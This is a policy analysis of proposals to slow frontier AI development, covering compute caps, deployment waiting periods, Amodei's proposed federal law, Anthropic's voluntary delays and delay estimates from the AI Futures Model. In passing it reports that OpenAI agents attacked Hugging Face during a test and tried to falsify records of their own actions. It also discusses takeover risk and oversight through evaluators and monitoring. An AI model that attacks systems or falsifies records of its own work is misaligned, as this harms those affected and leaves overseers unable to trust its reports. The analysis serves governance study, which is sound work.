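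The AI Futures Project had pointed out a related weakness in August. With a constant percentage, most of the extra time comes while AI is still relatively weak. The group would rather have that time later, when mistakes are more dangerous and more capable AI could help with safety research. A cap that tightened as models improved would shift some of the extra time to that later period, but someone would have to decide when to tighten it.

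Dean and Larsen call a year "most likely insufficient" to prevent an AI takeover. They would use it to set up a longer-lasting measure, either Plan A, the group's negotiated international slowdown, or Plan S, an international halt. The cap's value therefore depends heavily on how well governments would use the year. If governments did nothing, companies would reach the same dangerous systems about a year later, with whatever additional safety research had been done by then.

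### Does progress depend more on chips or on AI labour?

Tadepalli argues that chips have caused much of the recent acceleration, and he concludes that this favours rules that restrict research computing power. METR attributed about 80 percent of the acceleration at Anthropic to AI, but Tadepalli puts AI's share below 50 percent, because a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong incentive to give them more chips.

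The same formula shows how much the extra chips could matter. Suppose methods improve 2.5 times as fast as before, which is at the lower end of Cotra's main estimate. Labour would have had to grow 5.3-fold if research computing power stayed fixed, but only 2.5-fold if computing power grew in step with it. In the second case, AI would be contributing less than half as much labour as in the first.

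METR found that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration, but this doesn't rule out Tadepalli's explanation, which concerns the chips that researchers use to test ideas. His correction is partly about how to assign credit. If Anthropic gave its researchers more chips because AI had made them more productive, AI was still the original cause. But regulators have more reason to care about what would happen without the extra chips. Tadepalli has a good point there, because a cap would have prevented much of the growth in research computing power.

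The formula also gives some support for restricting AI labour instead. Its exponent is slightly higher for labour than for chips, and AI labour can grow quickly. If labour grew tenfold while chips stayed fixed, methods would still improve about 3.5 times as fast. To reduce the speed to the same 52 percent without restricting chips, a government would have to remove about 70 percent of the labour. That is impossible while people do most of the work, but could become possible once AI does.

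### Waiting periods and freezes

On 24 November, Lifland and Dean (2026), in *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, compared a compute cap with two rules that restrict AI labour instead. The first is a lag, which is a waiting period for new models. Their version exempts new models that are no more capable than the older ones already permitted. The second is a freeze, under which a government sets a level of capability and no company may use a model above it for AI research.

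Suppose a company finishes a better model every three months and has to wait nine months before using each one in its research. In October it would do its research with January's model, and the following January it could switch to April's. Its AI assistants would keep improving, but always nine months late. Under a freeze they would stop improving, at least until the government raised the level. Human researchers could continue under either rule, with as many chips as the company wanted to give them.

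Lifland and Dean also distinguish rules that restrict only a company's internal use of a model from "uniform" rules that restrict customers as well. An internal-only rule lets the company earn money from a model at once. The public would also get models before the company's own researchers could use them, which AI Futures counted as an advantage in its August proposals because society would have longer to respond. But customers would be using a model that the company had had less time to study, and one of them might be a competitor doing AI research. A uniform rule avoids both problems, but the company loses considerable revenue and new capabilities stay out of public view for longer.

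The effect of a waiting period depends on how fast AI is improving. If capability doubled every year, a model nine months behind would have about 60 percent of the latest model's capability. If it doubled every three months, the older model would have an eighth. A waiting period has the most effect when progress is fastest, which is when AI Futures thinks a slowdown is most valuable. It also has a political advantage, because people who doubt that AI will ever improve itself rapidly should expect it to have little effect. A compute cap lacks the waiting period's protection against sabotage, since a company could still give its newest and least understood model the most sensitive part of the remaining research.

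A cap has the advantage of working immediately, because it takes away researchers' chips, which already matter a great deal. Restrictions on AI labour matter more as AI does more of the research. Overall, Lifland and Dean rate caps as similarly good to these restrictions or slightly better. Setting politics aside, they would combine the two, using the cap for an immediate slowdown and the waiting period or freeze for its longer-term benefits. If one were much easier to get adopted, they would push for that one. They wrote the comparison quickly, and Lifland thought it very possible that he would change his mind. They were responding to the Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger, who preferred to block internal use.

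The preference for caps is therefore weak, and the case for combining caps with waiting periods is stronger. A company under a cap would try to get the most out of its remaining chips, and one of the easiest ways would be to use a better AI research assistant. A company under a waiting period could make up for its older assistants by running many more copies of them. Each rule limits the obvious way of compensating for the other. Auditors could also use much of the same log to enforce both rules, because it records which model did what.

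Anna Wang's *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (2026) had already described how a waiting period might work. During training, a company regularly saves copies of the model, called checkpoints. Before using a checkpoint for anything except safety testing, the company would have to send an auditor a hash, a short code calculated from the model's exact values. Even a tiny change to the model produces a different code, so the auditor could later confirm which version the company had tested without having a copy of the model. The company would then have to wait a fixed number of days, 10 at first and perhaps as many as 90 later. Wang expects longer waits to become necessary because some faults take time to appear, such as those that arise when many agents work together or a model carries out a long task.

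The company could go on training the model during the wait. Wang considered forbidding this too, but thought that companies would then submit fewer checkpoints for testing and that unused improvements to their algorithms would pile up. Under Wang's rule, the company would never have to stop. It would always work with a version at least 10 days old, a very small delay compared with the nine months that AI Futures had suggested in August. The rule is mainly meant to guarantee some time for testing before a new model gets access to the company's own systems.

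The rule would apply once any checkpoint was substantially more capable than the last model to complete its wait. Somebody would have to decide what "substantially" means, and a company might try to advance in steps too small to count. Wang proposes penalising companies that wrongly claim an exemption. In an emergency, the auditor could release one checkpoint early, for example if the company needed a corrected model to counter a harmful one already causing damage.

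### What counts as capabilities research?

The AI Futures Project posted the cap proposal on its blog on 18 November. The same day, Leicht remarked that it is very easy to say one wants to pace AI, but much harder to defend any of the flawed mechanisms for doing it. The hardest part of the cap to defend is probably the definition of capabilities research.

Much safety research also makes models more useful. For example, training a model to follow instructions more faithfully makes it less likely to do something its users didn't want, and also makes it a better research assistant. In August the AI Futures Project expected most research to advance both safety and capabilities, so it wanted companies to publish whatever they did with their safety share. That share would start at a minimum of about 5 percent of their computing power, low enough to do little harm if companies used all of it on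 capabilities, and rise to 25 percent if the arrangement worked.

In November, Dean and Larsen returned to classification. Since they count mixed work as capabilities research, the team in the example would have to use part of the company's 15 percent. This makes cheating harder, because a company can't exempt a project by pointing to some benefit for safety. But mixed safety research would also have to compete with pure capabilities research for a very small pool of chips. A company under commercial pressure might well cut the mixed work first, even though it includes some of the most practical safety research. Compulsory publication would avoid that problem, but companies would be reluctant to use their best code and methods in research they had to publish, so the results might not apply to their real models.

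Dean and Larsen reply that the exact boundary doesn't matter much, as long as a company can't make large gains in capability with computing power that it classifies as something else. This standard is reasonable, because a regulator can know roughly how much progress happens outside the cap without labeling every project correctly. In August the group assumed that safety research on 25 percent of a company's computing power would advance capabilities as much as an extra 5 percent devoted to capabilities research. At that rate, the 11 percent for other research in the reallocated example would add about 2 percentage points to the effective capabilities share, which is tolerable. But the rate is only an assumption, and a cap would give companies an incentive to raise it. For example, a researcher choosing between two equally good safety projects would have a new reason to pick the one that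 also improved the model.

Such side effects also matter in Gan's analysis. He finds that a regulator loses little by committing to fixed percentages before anyone knows how well safety research works, as long as that research does not also advance capabilities. If it does, the regulator has more to gain from learning about the effect before choosing the percentages.

### Taking the chips from customers instead

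Gan's main result is a more basic objection to the cap. He finds that moving chips to safety research from serving customers, and taking none from capabilities research, can reduce the danger almost as much as the best rule he tested that also slows capabilities research.

He takes several of his assumptions from the August example by AI Futures. AI goes from fully automating coding to outperforming top human experts in 18 months, and at full speed there is a 75 percent chance that people permanently lose control. The company starts by using 50 percent of its computing power for capabilities research, 5 percent for safety research and 45 percent for serving customers. Some of the danger builds up with every month that a model of a given strength is in use, and some comes from each step up in capability, however long the step takes. Safety research produces knowledge that reduces all later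 danger.

Slowing capabilities research allows more time to gain this knowledge, but it also prolongs exposure to the danger at each level of capability. Whichever source the company uses, customers either lose computing power directly or wait longer for better models and for the chips that will become available when capabilities research is finished.

Gan then limits customers' losses to the equivalent of about 2.1 months of their average service and allows no level of capability to arrive more than 12 months late. Within those limits, taking chips only from customers, mostly at the start, reduces the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 51 percent. The best rule he tested that could also cut capabilities research lowers it by only another 0.91 percentage points. If the danger at full speed is 25 percent, taking chips from customers lowers it to 14 percent, again within one percentage point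 of the best alternative. Starting early helps because knowledge gained at the start protects against more of the later danger, and because customers value the chips less while the models are still weak.

Dean and Larsen's reallocated example moves chips in almost the opposite direction. The share for capabilities research falls by 45 percentage points, while the share for customers rises by 32 and the shares for safeguards and other research rise by 7 each. On Gan's baseline assumptions, a company could get nearly all of the available safety benefit without slowing capabilities research.

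But his result depends on how much of its computing power the company already uses for capabilities research. If the share is above 64 percent, the company loses less by taking chips for safety from capabilities research. In Dean and Larsen's example, the share is exactly 64 percent. Gan also reports that, according to one frontier company's 2026 accounts, at least 73 percent of its spending on computing power went to something other than serving paying customers. He concludes that this company should take the chips from capabilities research. The 73 percent presumably includes some safety research and idle machines, so the margin above 64 percent is smaller than it looks, but the figure still suggests that his baseline of 50 percent is too low for at least one important company.

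What happens to the chips when capabilities research ends also matters. If they can all serve customers immediately, the customers' share jumps from 45 to 95 percent, so customers lose a lot from any delay in finishing the research. If none of them can, the share stays at 45 percent and customers lose little. Gan calculates that taking computing power from customers sacrifices less than taking it from capabilities research if the customers' share would rise above 63.5 percent, and more if it would stay below that. Anthropic's stock market filing contains evidence for both possibilities. The company describes its computing power as a single pool that it can redirect, but warns that some of its leased equipment might not suit its needs if they changed.

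A more ambitious safety programme also strengthens the case for cutting capabilities research, because customers miss each additional chip more as they have fewer left. When Gan triples the amount of service that customers may lose, taking chips from capabilities research does less harm than taking them from customers, however useful the research chips would later be to customers. This fits the position of AI Futures, which would almost certainly not find it acceptable to stop at a 51 percent chance of catastrophe.

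The model also leaves out the main benefit that Dean and Larsen expect from a slower pace, which is time for governments to negotiate an international agreement. It covers only one company, so an extra year is valuable only for the safety research the company does in that time. If the year led to an agreement, the cap would be much more valuable than Gan estimates. His result is a stronger objection to letting the company decide where the spare chips go than to the cap itself. A cap alone would let the company give all of them to customers and none to safety research. The August proposals would have prevented this by setting a minimum share for safety, and a government could add a similar minimum to the cap.

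## 30 November 2026: what Amodei proposed and what Anthropic did

Six days after Lifland and Dean compared compute caps with waiting periods, Amodei proposed that Congress require a waiting period. He was also open to limits on computing power, but less enthusiastic about them. His essay, which ABC News put at more than 4,000 words, outlines a federal law for frontier AI and then lists similar steps Anthropic was already taking. He called the outline an early one, and Congress would have to add a good deal of detail before voting on it.

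### Why Amodei wants to slow down but not stop

Amodei starts by arguing that the chance of an AI disaster depends on what developers and governments do, and is not fixed in advance. Whether someone can use a model to build a biological weapon depends on the developer's safeguards and how it tests them. Whether people lose control of a model depends on how carefully the developer trained it, how well researchers can see what is happening inside it, and whether the developer will hold it back when something looks wrong. Well-built AI could also help defend against AI that others build carelessly. Amodei concedes that nobody can reduce the risk to zero, but he thinks the right choices can make it "very small".

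Developers' choices clearly matter. OpenAI, for example, had given some of its agents impossible tasks and left them a way to communicate, and both mistakes contributed to the attack on Hugging Face. But even good choices might not make the risk very small, because it can stay high whatever developers do if nobody yet knows how to solve the central problem. Mowshowitz complains that Amodei asserts his optimism instead of arguing for it, and describes the view as a belief that operational excellence and a moderate amount of caution will be enough. Whether they will be enough depends mostly on how hard it is to align systems more capable than people, a problem Lifland thinks will take many years to work out.

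If the builder's choices matter this much, it also matters who the builders are. Amodei's "Race to the Top" relies partly on pressure from recruits and customers. He also expects other companies to adopt the safety methods that a careful company publishes, and he thinks its public analyses of risk help society supervise the whole industry. He says many recruits joined Anthropic because of a particular practice, and he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. Once a few have, he says, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He thinks this works to some extent even for a company that isn't in the lead.

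The account is plausible, but the evidence for it is Amodei's own recollection. Mowshowitz likes the recruiting story but worries that a candidate might praise a practice mainly to fit in at Anthropic, which would mislead the other company about how much recruits care about it. The mechanism should also work best for practices that are easy to copy, because a competitor has much less reason to imitate one that sets it back by months. Amodei accepts that commercial competition can push companies towards less safety, which helps explain why he wants a law as well.

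Amodei gives three reasons for rejecting a pause: authoritarian states must not build AI first, the benefits of AI are great, and he believes companies can build it safely. He says Anthropic would stop building it if it ever stopped believing that. These are mostly reasons to think a pause is undesirable. Only the first bears much on whether a pause is feasible, because an American pause would not prevent China from continuing.

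Amodei nevertheless thinks the United States has room to slow down somewhat. He estimates that American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. According to Mowshowitz, Amodei considers this a large enough lead for reasonable precautions, and he wants to restrain China by other means, including three bills known as MATCH, AI Overwatch and Chip Security. He also welcomed a hotline for reporting AI incidents that the White House had agreed on with China.

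### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

The leading American companies had already accepted some outside scrutiny, at least on paper. On 29 September, 17 days after Amodei's first essay, President Trump and six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* describes four layers of oversight and names Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI among the signatories. Anthropic and Nvidia also took part in the White House meeting. Amodei mentions the Accord as progress because it recommended industry-wide steps similar to the embedded evaluators he had asked for.

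*Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord* (Kanchwala) points out that the Accord creates no legally binding rules. A company could break its commitment to audits without breaking the law. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." According to Open Magazine, the White House was considering whether to give the agreement legal force.

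By the end of November a law had become more likely. Johnson (2026) noted in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* that voters' hostility to AI and data centres had partly defined the midterm elections that month. Hakeem Jeffries, the Democratic leader in the House, had said in September that AI regulation would be a top priority for a Democratic majority. But a bill would need Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto, and judging by the Accord, he seemed to prefer letting the companies supervise themselves.

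### Five principles for a federal law

Amodei's rules would apply only to companies at or near the frontier, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*. The table gives the main responsibility and the timing for each rule.

| Principle | Who would act | When |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | The company | Each time it starts training a new frontier model or using one internally |
| Testing and auditing | Government agencies, or testers they license; the government could block a model | The power to block covers training, internal use and release |
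| Embedded evaluators | Outside assessors working inside the company | Throughout, whichever model the company is working on |
| Speed limit on recursive self-improvement | The company would wait; an agency could lengthen the wait | After training, for perhaps 60 to 90 days at first |
| Pacing the frontier | A government agency | When a model reaches a set level of capability without matching progress on safety |

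Anthropic had long supported compulsory risk assessments for models that companies sell. In the passages that Lifland quotes, Amodei proposes that companies also be required to assess the risks from alignment, monitoring and security when they begin to train a frontier model or use it internally. The earlier timing makes sense, since a company's own researchers may use a model well before the public does, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face were taking a test at the time. But an assessment at the start of training would be partly a forecast, because the model would not exist yet.

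Companies would also have to disclose serious incidents "attributed to that model". A law would need to define "serious" and specify who decides which model caused an incident. That could be difficult, because a company might not know at first what had happened. METR found, for example, that OpenAI's agents had tried to falsify records of their own actions.

An assessment by the company would not stop anything by itself, so Amodei also proposes compulsory testing by government agencies or organisations they license. The government would have the power to block a release, an internal deployment or a training run that presents an "unacceptable risk to the public". He wants a well-defined administrative process so that officials cannot make these decisions arbitrarily or in secret.

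Lawmakers would have to decide how much risk is unacceptable and who has the burden of proof. In doubtful cases, a company could go ahead if the government had to show that the model was dangerous, but not if the company had to show that it was safe. Many cases will probably be doubtful as long as the tests are crude, so the burden of proof could matter as much as the quality of the tests.

The third principle would require every frontier company to accept embedded evaluators, as Anthropic already had. The evaluators would judge whether a company's safety practices and risk controls were adequate, and check that they worked as the company described. Making evaluators compulsory would address part of Karpf's criticism of voluntary ones. The law would still have to specify who chooses and pays the evaluators, what happens when they find a control inadequate, and what they may publish if the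 company objects. Anthropic's redactions to METR's report show how much the right to publish could matter.

#### The waiting period

The speed limit is the newest part of the outline. Parekh believes it is the first proposal of its kind from the head of a frontier company. It came a few weeks after Anthropic said it had met its own threshold for AI dramatically speeding up its research (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*).

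Amodei wants to draw a line somewhere between the routine use of AI in research and "full RSI". Under his proposal, nobody could use a frontier model "with significantly greater capabilities" to improve future frontier models until a waiting period had passed. This would initially last perhaps 60 to 90 days, and a qualified agency could extend it substantially.

*A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) quotes Amodei's comparison of the rule to "a control rod that limits the speed of the AI automation loop". A control rod absorbs some of the neutrons that keep a nuclear reaction going, and operators can push it further in if the reaction runs too fast. Similarly, the agency could choose to lengthen the wait to slow the loop. But control rods can also shut a reactor down, and the waiting period would not stop a company's research, which could continue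 with the models it already had.

Enforcing this would require defining several terms. As with Wang's rule, somebody would have to decide how large an improvement counts. It also isn't obvious when the waiting period should start, since companies often keep training a model after they have a usable version. If the period starts with that version, a company could avoid most of the wait for a much stronger later one. If every further round of training restarts the period, a company that keeps improving a model might never be free to use it. Wang's proposal to register saved versions of a model with an auditor was meant to address this kind of problem.

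Read literally, Amodei's wording also covers customers. During the waiting period, a company would have to either watch for customers using the model for AI research or wait to sell it.

#### Blocking models at capability thresholds

For the last principle, pacing the frontier, Amodei discusses two methods. One is to limit the computing power that companies use for AI research and development, as Dean and Larsen had proposed twelve days earlier. The other is to stop companies from training or deploying models that pass certain capability levels "without corresponding improvements in safety and security". Johnson reports that Amodei is open to both but prefers the second because it gives companies an incentive to build safer technology. The federal Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence could decide when to block a model, if Congress gave it the power.

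The argument about incentives has some force, because a compute cap slows careful and careless companies equally, while Amodei's rule would let a company that solved the safety problem go ahead. AI Futures itself thought in August that limiting risk directly was probably the ideal system. But somebody then has to judge whether safety has kept up, and the group's main criticism of Amodei's preference is that nobody can yet do this well enough.

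The principle overlaps with the power to block under testing and auditing. It seems that the government would use that power after finding an unacceptable risk in a particular model, while the principle would require evidence of better safety at a capability level chosen in advance. Either way, the government could halt a company's training run, so Amodei accepts compulsory pauses for individual models, though he rejects a halt to AI development as a whole.

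Lawmakers would have to choose the thresholds and a way to measure capability. According to Parekh, Amodei credited OpenAI with a new measure based on perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text. A model that gives each correct next piece of text a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10, and better predictors have lower perplexity. The measure is precise, and it can still distinguish between models that answer every question on a benchmark correctly. But it is only an indirect guide to danger. Two models that predict text equally well could differ greatly in their ability to break into computers, depending on how their developers trained them afterwards.

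#### State laws and liability

Amodei described his proposed federal law as "a floor rather than a ceiling" (quoted in Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). States could go further "in most areas", which allows for exceptions, and companies would no doubt press for them.

He also wants to keep existing tort liability, under which people can sue a company whose lack of reasonable care has harmed them. Complying with the new law would not protect a company from such a suit. Mowshowitz agrees with Amodei on both points and agrees that liability alone isn't enough. One reason is that courts usually award damages after the harm, and the damage from an AI catastrophe could exceed what a company could pay.

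### What Anthropic did without a law

Amodei presents Anthropic's measures as first steps towards following these principles voluntarily, and hopes to formalise them over time. Parekh notes that, for now, they are experiments, not permanent commitments. By 30 November Anthropic had carried out some of them and only promised others. Several depend on Anthropic's later judgement.

#### Delays already in force

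Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve the model's alignment and protect its weights (the model's adjustable values) from theft. Amodei said the delay was "not due to any safety or security incidents", or to a credible concern that one had occurred, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). He called the decision proactive.

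Many people in the industry had been wondering about a different explanation. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reported rumours from the preceding weekend that Anthropic had made a breakthrough in using AI to defeat encryption, which some experts dismissed as overblown. On 5 December Anthropic and OpenAI said in a joint statement that each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, while testing unreleased models. Amodei's denial covers only safety incidents, and finding a weakness in a test is not one, so the statement doesn't contradict him. But his denial leaves open whether the abilities of Anthropic's unreleased models influenced the decision.

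Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic led by three months, six weeks would be nearly half its lead. It would be an eighth to a quarter of a six-to-twelve-month lead over China. Anthropic would lose at most these fractions of its lead by waiting, because its researchers could keep improving their methods in the meantime.

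Anthropic had also paused the general release of new frontier models, which delayed some launches, after finding that its misuse classifiers, the programs that look for harmful uses of a model, did not meet the standard it wanted for more capable models. The pause has no fixed length and applies to models that come before the one whose pretraining Anthropic postponed. Some news reports confused the pause with the training delay and wrongly described a six-week delay to a release.

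In another case, Anthropic delayed full internal deployment of a frontier model. Staff had only limited use of it while the company continued testing and strengthened its monitoring and controls. This comes closest to what Amodei wants the law to require, since Anthropic restricted its own employees' use of a new model.

#### Staff, security and evaluators

In recent months Anthropic had moved dozens of technical staff indefinitely to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards. Most came from the teams that handle pretraining, inference and reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from graded attempts at tasks. On 30 November more than 100 others were still moving, including several of the most senior capabilities leaders.

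Anthropic probably lost more through these transfers than one would expect from the number alone. METR had found that AI was not yet making major contributions on its own to the most important parts of training, so the company could not easily replace experienced leaders with more copies of Claude. How much the transfers slow its research also depends on how many people stayed behind and whether Anthropic hires replacements.

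Anthropic said it had found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, using its own models to find many of them. The number is hard to interpret without knowing how serious the issues were or how many remain. The company had also set up restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models.

Embedded evaluators were also already at work. Johnson names METR, SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, and says they have "employee-like access" to Anthropic's models. They can check some of the other measures on the public's behalf, because the public can see whether Anthropic releases a model but not whether it has secretly started training one.

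#### What depends on January

Amodei said Anthropic would extend the pretraining delay if it was not satisfied with its safety and security progress by January. The release pause also has no fixed end date and lasts until the classifiers improve. In both cases Anthropic decides whether it has done enough, and it had not committed to accepting an evaluator's verdict. Still, the conditions give outsiders something to ask about in January, which a fixed six-week delay would not have done.

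#### The 14-day experiment

Anthropic promised that each time it finishes training a model that "advances the frontier of capabilities", it will wait 14 days before using the model for research meant to make later models more capable. Staff may still use the model for safety and security work during that time, and Amodei said the waiting period might get longer. Häggström (2026) calls the commitment lame and quotes it in full in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*.

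The 14-day wait is less than a quarter of 60 days, the shortest wait he recommends for the law. If Anthropic finished a significantly better model every 90 days, its researchers could use the newest model for 76 of those days with a 14-day wait, but for only 30 with a 60-day wait. With a 90-day wait, they would always be one model behind.

The Straits Times attributed the gap to the pressure on AI companies to satisfy investors and keep up in the race. A more sympathetic explanation is that a rule Anthropic adopts alone puts only Anthropic at a disadvantage, while a law would slow its competitors as well. Those competitors showed little sign of slowing down voluntarily. According to Constantin, the day before the essay appeared, Google DeepMind credited self-improvement for a leap in its Gemini models.

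A model that starts pretraining in January will not trigger the wait until its training ends. Anthropic might apply the rule sooner if further training of an existing model advances the frontier. Either way, it will have to decide which research is meant to improve capabilities, a problem Dean and Larsen also faced with their cap.

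## 1 December 2026: what AI Futures welcomed and how much delay it expects

In his reply, Lifland commends Amodei for publishing his thoughts and then goes through the proposed rules. He also estimates how long several of the measures would delay dangerous AI. For example, he estimates that a six-week delay to a training run would delay it by only two or three days, but that a 14-day wait would delay it by up to four weeks.

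### The rules AI Futures supports

Lifland gives only one sentence to risk assessments, testing and embedded evaluators: "We support all three of these." This fits the AI Futures Project's August proposals, which already relied on auditors inside the companies. The three rules would help a government tell whether a company was taking unacceptable risks and whether it was obeying any other rule that did slow it down, though they would not slow anyone down directly.

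Lifland has more reservations about giving the government power to block models. He doubts that the administrative process Amodei wants can avoid contested judgement calls, given the current state of the science of risk assessment. He sees "many huge problems" with the power but still wants the government to have it, because the alternative is to trust companies to weigh the risks and benefits of their own work on the public's behalf.

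METR and Anthropic had already disagreed about whether the company's July models had crossed its threshold for AI-driven acceleration. A clear procedure could have made both sides give their reasons, but it would not have made the speed-up easier to measure. A government deciding whether to block a model would face the same kind of uncertainty, with much more at stake. Officials may well judge badly, but a company has a commercial reason to judge in its own favour. That is a good argument for giving the government the power to block models, but a weaker one for making case-by-case blocking the main way to slow AI, an approach Lifland opposes.

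He is more enthusiastic about the waiting period. AI Futures had suggested one in August, lasting perhaps nine months. He calls 60 to 90 days a good first step but recommends a longer wait, because the shorter one alone would slow the intelligence explosion much less than he wants.

### How the AI Futures Model works

Lifland's estimates come from the AI Futures Model, which simulates a leading company that uses its own AI to improve its software. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) explains the basic design. The main inputs are the company's computing power and its human staff, both of which grow over time. People and AI agents write the code for experiments, which run on the company's computing power. How much the company learns from each experiment depends on "research taste", the skill of choosing good directions, selecting experiments and drawing the right lessons from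 them.

The company's findings make its software more efficient, so it gets more capability from the same amount of training. Each further gain takes more research than the last because the easier ideas run out. The model multiplies software efficiency by the computing power used in training to get effective compute. More effective compute produces AI that codes better and has better taste, which speeds up the next round of research.

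The simulation has three stages, and in the first, AI takes over coding. The group prefers to date the end of this stage from the trend in how much AI speeds up software engineers, and the AI Futures Project published a simple version of the calculation in August. Kokotajlo's median guesses were that engineers were already working twice as fast, that the excess over normal speed doubled every five months, and that the stage would end at a 20-fold speed-up. The excess therefore had to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.25 doublings, or 21 months, and puts the end of the stage in spring 2028. By November Lifland and colleagues thought this forecast was too slow.

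The second stage, in which AI acquires research taste, ends with a SAR, whose taste matches the best human researcher's. Under the model, a SAR may need at most 1 percent of the company's computing power for research decisions and 5 percent for coding. Without these limits, a system could count as a SAR even if it needed too much computing power to replace anyone.

In the third stage, AI improves itself and human researchers contribute nothing. This stage includes the milestone of TED-AI, a system at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Concretely, given the resources of a large technology company and three months to prepare, it could fully automate 95 percent of remote jobs in the United States, though not necessarily all at the same time.

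The third stage is the hardest to model. In the December 2025 version, with Lifland's median settings, if only taste improved, each doubling of AI's contribution to research speed would take 20 percent longer than the one before. But in 38 percent of the simulations, the doublings came faster and faster. A growing supply of chips can keep progress accelerating in either case. Lifland raised his estimate of how quickly taste improves after seeing early results from an evaluation by the company P-Zero Research.

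METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) covers only the time until AI automates nearly all AI research, so it leaves out the third stage. It notes that progress could be faster than it predicts if superhuman taste made research far more efficient. According to METR, neither model tracks how AI's effects on the wider economy would feed back into AI progress.

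AI Futures Project said that data supported only some of the model's settings and that the rest were "intuitive guesses". Kokotajlo didn't trust the model very much on when a takeoff, the period of rapid self-improvement, would begin, and he trusted it even less on how fast the takeoff would be. The conversion from skill at AI research to skill at everything else is also very rough. The estimated delays to a TED-AI therefore deserve less confidence than those to a SAR.

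Until August, the AI Futures Project's model was of little use for studying pacing because it assumed that better software improved a company's AI immediately. The group then added explicit training runs, since a company has to train a new AI before it can benefit from most software improvements. This change made very fast takeoffs less likely in the model and let the group test policies that reduce the computing power available for AI development. At the same time, the group clarified that its forecasts assume companies go as fast as is technically feasible, so it measures delays against that pace.

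### The estimates

The table gives Lifland's median estimates. For the training delay he gives a single figure, which refers to dangerous capabilities in general.

| Measure | Delay to SAR | Delay to TED-AI |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting period of 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |
| Waiting period of 14 days, kept up throughout takeoff | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| Six-week delay to pretraining, while research continues | 2 to 3 days, for dangerous capabilities | No separate figure |

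For comparison, Dean and Larsen expected a 15 percent compute cap to delay the intelligence explosion by about a year.

The estimates for the longer wait assume that it begins in January 2027 and covers every incremental improvement to a model. Lifland calls this generous, so the figures are closer to the rule's best case than to what Congress is likely to get. He also warns that they are highly uncertain and are medians of wide distributions. Many of the simulations presumably give a much longer or shorter delay. The policy explorer on the model's website lets readers follow a single example trajectory, which can make the result look more definite than it is.

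### Why a 14-day wait can cause a 28-day delay

A waiting period delays the company a little each time its models improve. Suppose each improvement makes its research 10 percent faster, but always arrives 14 days late. In those 14 days the company does work that would have taken about 12.7 days at the new speed, so each improvement sets it back 1.3 days. After ten improvements, its research is 2.6 times as fast as at the start, and it is 13 days behind where it would have been without the waiting period.

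A short equation generalises this. Let *x*(*t*) be the capability of the company's best model at time *t*, and let *g*(*x*) be the speed of research when the company uses a model of capability *x*. Without a waiting period, d*x*/d*t* = *g*(*x*(*t*)). With a waiting period of length *L*, the company has to use the model it had *L* days ago:

d*x*/d*t* = *g*(*x*(*t* − *L*))

If *L* is short, the older model is behind by about *L* times the current speed of progress, or *L* · *g*(*x*). Research then runs at about *g*(*x*) · (1 − *L* · *g*′(*x*)), where *g*′ is the rate at which research speeds up as capability rises. Adding up the lost time all the way to a milestone gives

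delay ≈ *L* × ln(*g*₁/*g*₀)

where *g*₀ is the speed of research at the start, *g*₁ is the speed at the milestone, and ln is the natural logarithm. If research speeds up 2.7-fold, the logarithm is 1 and a 14-day wait causes a 14-day delay. If it speeds up 7.4-fold, the logarithm is 2 and the delay is 28 days.

These results match Lifland's estimates of about two and four weeks, but the equation is only an illustration. The AI Futures Model is far more detailed and may not contain speed-ups of exactly this size. Gould and Bostock estimate that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by 126 days, or 2.1 times the wait. In this equation, that ratio corresponds to research speeding up about eightfold.

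The logarithm makes the delay less sensitive to mistakes about the speed of progress. If research speeds up twice as much as forecasters thought, a 14-day wait causes only about ten more days of delay than they forecast. This matters because the AI Futures Model badly underestimated the recent acceleration at Anthropic. An error like that can move the expected date of a SAR by a year or more but change the effect of a short wait by only days.

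The delay also depends on how much research speeds up, and hardly at all on how long the speedup takes. A 7.4-fold increase over two years produces the same four-week delay as one over a single year. Four weeks is a larger share of the shorter period, but it still leaves only four weeks for safety research or negotiation.

The approximation becomes less accurate for longer waits. If research would otherwise speed up 2.7-fold over nine months, the formula gives a 90-day delay for a 90-day wait. Solving the equation directly gives 70 to 80 days, depending on whether the company may keep using its newest model when the rule begins. This may partly explain why Lifland gives the same rough figure, two months, for the whole range from 60 to 90 days.

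A more serious limitation is that the equation attributes all of the speedup in research to better models. Extra chips also speed up research, and a waiting period doesn't limit them. Tadepalli thinks AI accounts for less than half of the recent acceleration at Anthropic. If research speeds up 7.4-fold by the time of a TED-AI, but better models alone would have sped it up only 2.7-fold, a 14-day wait would cause a delay of at most about 14 days instead of 28. The AI Futures Model includes growth in computing power, so Lifland's figures already account for some of this.

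The equation also assumes that models improve smoothly and that the company doesn't respond to the rule. In practice, models improve in steps as companies finish new ones, and a company that had to use an older model could run more copies of it.

### What happens if the assumptions fail

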